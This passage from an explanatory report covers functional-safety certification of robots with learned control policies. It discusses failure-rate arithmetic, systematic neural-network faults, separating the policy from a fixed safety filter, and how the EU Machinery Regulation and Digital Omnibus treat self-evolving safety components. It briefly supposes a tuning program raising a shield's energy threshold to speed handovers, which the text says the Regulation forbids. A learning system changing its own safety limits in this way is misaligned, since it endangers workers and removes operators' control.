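| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |

The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often and for how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) explains how designers show that they have reached it, based on the reliability of the components, the structure of the system, the quality of its self-tests and its protection against faults that disable several parts at once.

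For example, suppose either of two channels can stop the arm, each fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, and a daily self-test finds any failure. Independent failures would disable both channels on the same day at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for instance through overheating, the rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Shared causes then account for almost all the risk, so the standard requires measures against them.

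This calculation works for parts that wear out or break at random. A neural network that fails to recognise a person in a dark coat has a *systematic* fault, which is present from the start and recurs whenever the situation does. A second copy of the network would miss the same person. The standard deals with software faults through rules for specifying, writing and checking the code, but DGUV reports that the software section of the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. An engineer therefore can't obtain a performance level for a learned policy by adding up component data, and demonstrating one by testing would take centuries.

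Developers avoid having to reassess safety after each retraining by keeping the policy outside the safety function. The certified part consists of the sensors that detect the person, the logic that triggers a stop and the brakes that stop the robot, and it stays fixed while the policy changes. This works only if the safety function can handle any command the policy sends and the policy can't change the function's settings or use up its computing time. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the robot standard now states functional-safety requirements outright instead of implying them.

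A mathematical proof doesn't replace this certification. The proof shows that a shield's algorithm is correct under stated assumptions, whereas a performance level applies to the equipment that runs it. A correct shield on an ordinary computer can still fail if the computer crashes. If the system that detects people is a neural network, the safety function also contains a learned component, so it isn't fully separate from the learned parts of the robot's control system.

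### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament, a third party must assess safety components that the regulation describes as having "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Machines with such a safety system built in must also be assessed, but only for that system. By contrast, a manufacturer of conventional devices for detecting people can declare conformity itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

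A learned policy behind a fixed filter doesn't perform a safety function, so it seems to fall outside this category, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep the policy and the filter separate. A learned system that detects people and triggers the stop is harder to classify. If it stops learning before it is sold, one could argue that it no longer evolves. Intertek (2025), a testing company with a commercial interest in such assessments, argues that it evolved during training and that most machine-learning components will probably need to meet the stricter requirements. The official guide may settle the question, though it won't be legally binding. As of November 2026, its editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

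The Regulation also limits what a robot may learn at work. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A tuning program that raised a shield's energy threshold to speed up handovers would probably break this rule. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year. The Regulation exempts machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, but this exemption may not cover a standard commercial arm bought by a laboratory.

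EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU's Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements. The amending text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and sets a deadline of 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

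Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objections in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They argue that the change leaves AI-specific safeguards unsettled until 2028 and could result in weaker ones. The delay is smaller than it sounds, because under the same amendment the AI Act's own requirements for AI in other regulated products apply only from 2 August 2028. Whether the safeguards will be weaker won't be clear until the Commission publishes its text. They give the example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of the cause. The Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions would help investigators in such a case, but only if the braking system counts as self-evolving.
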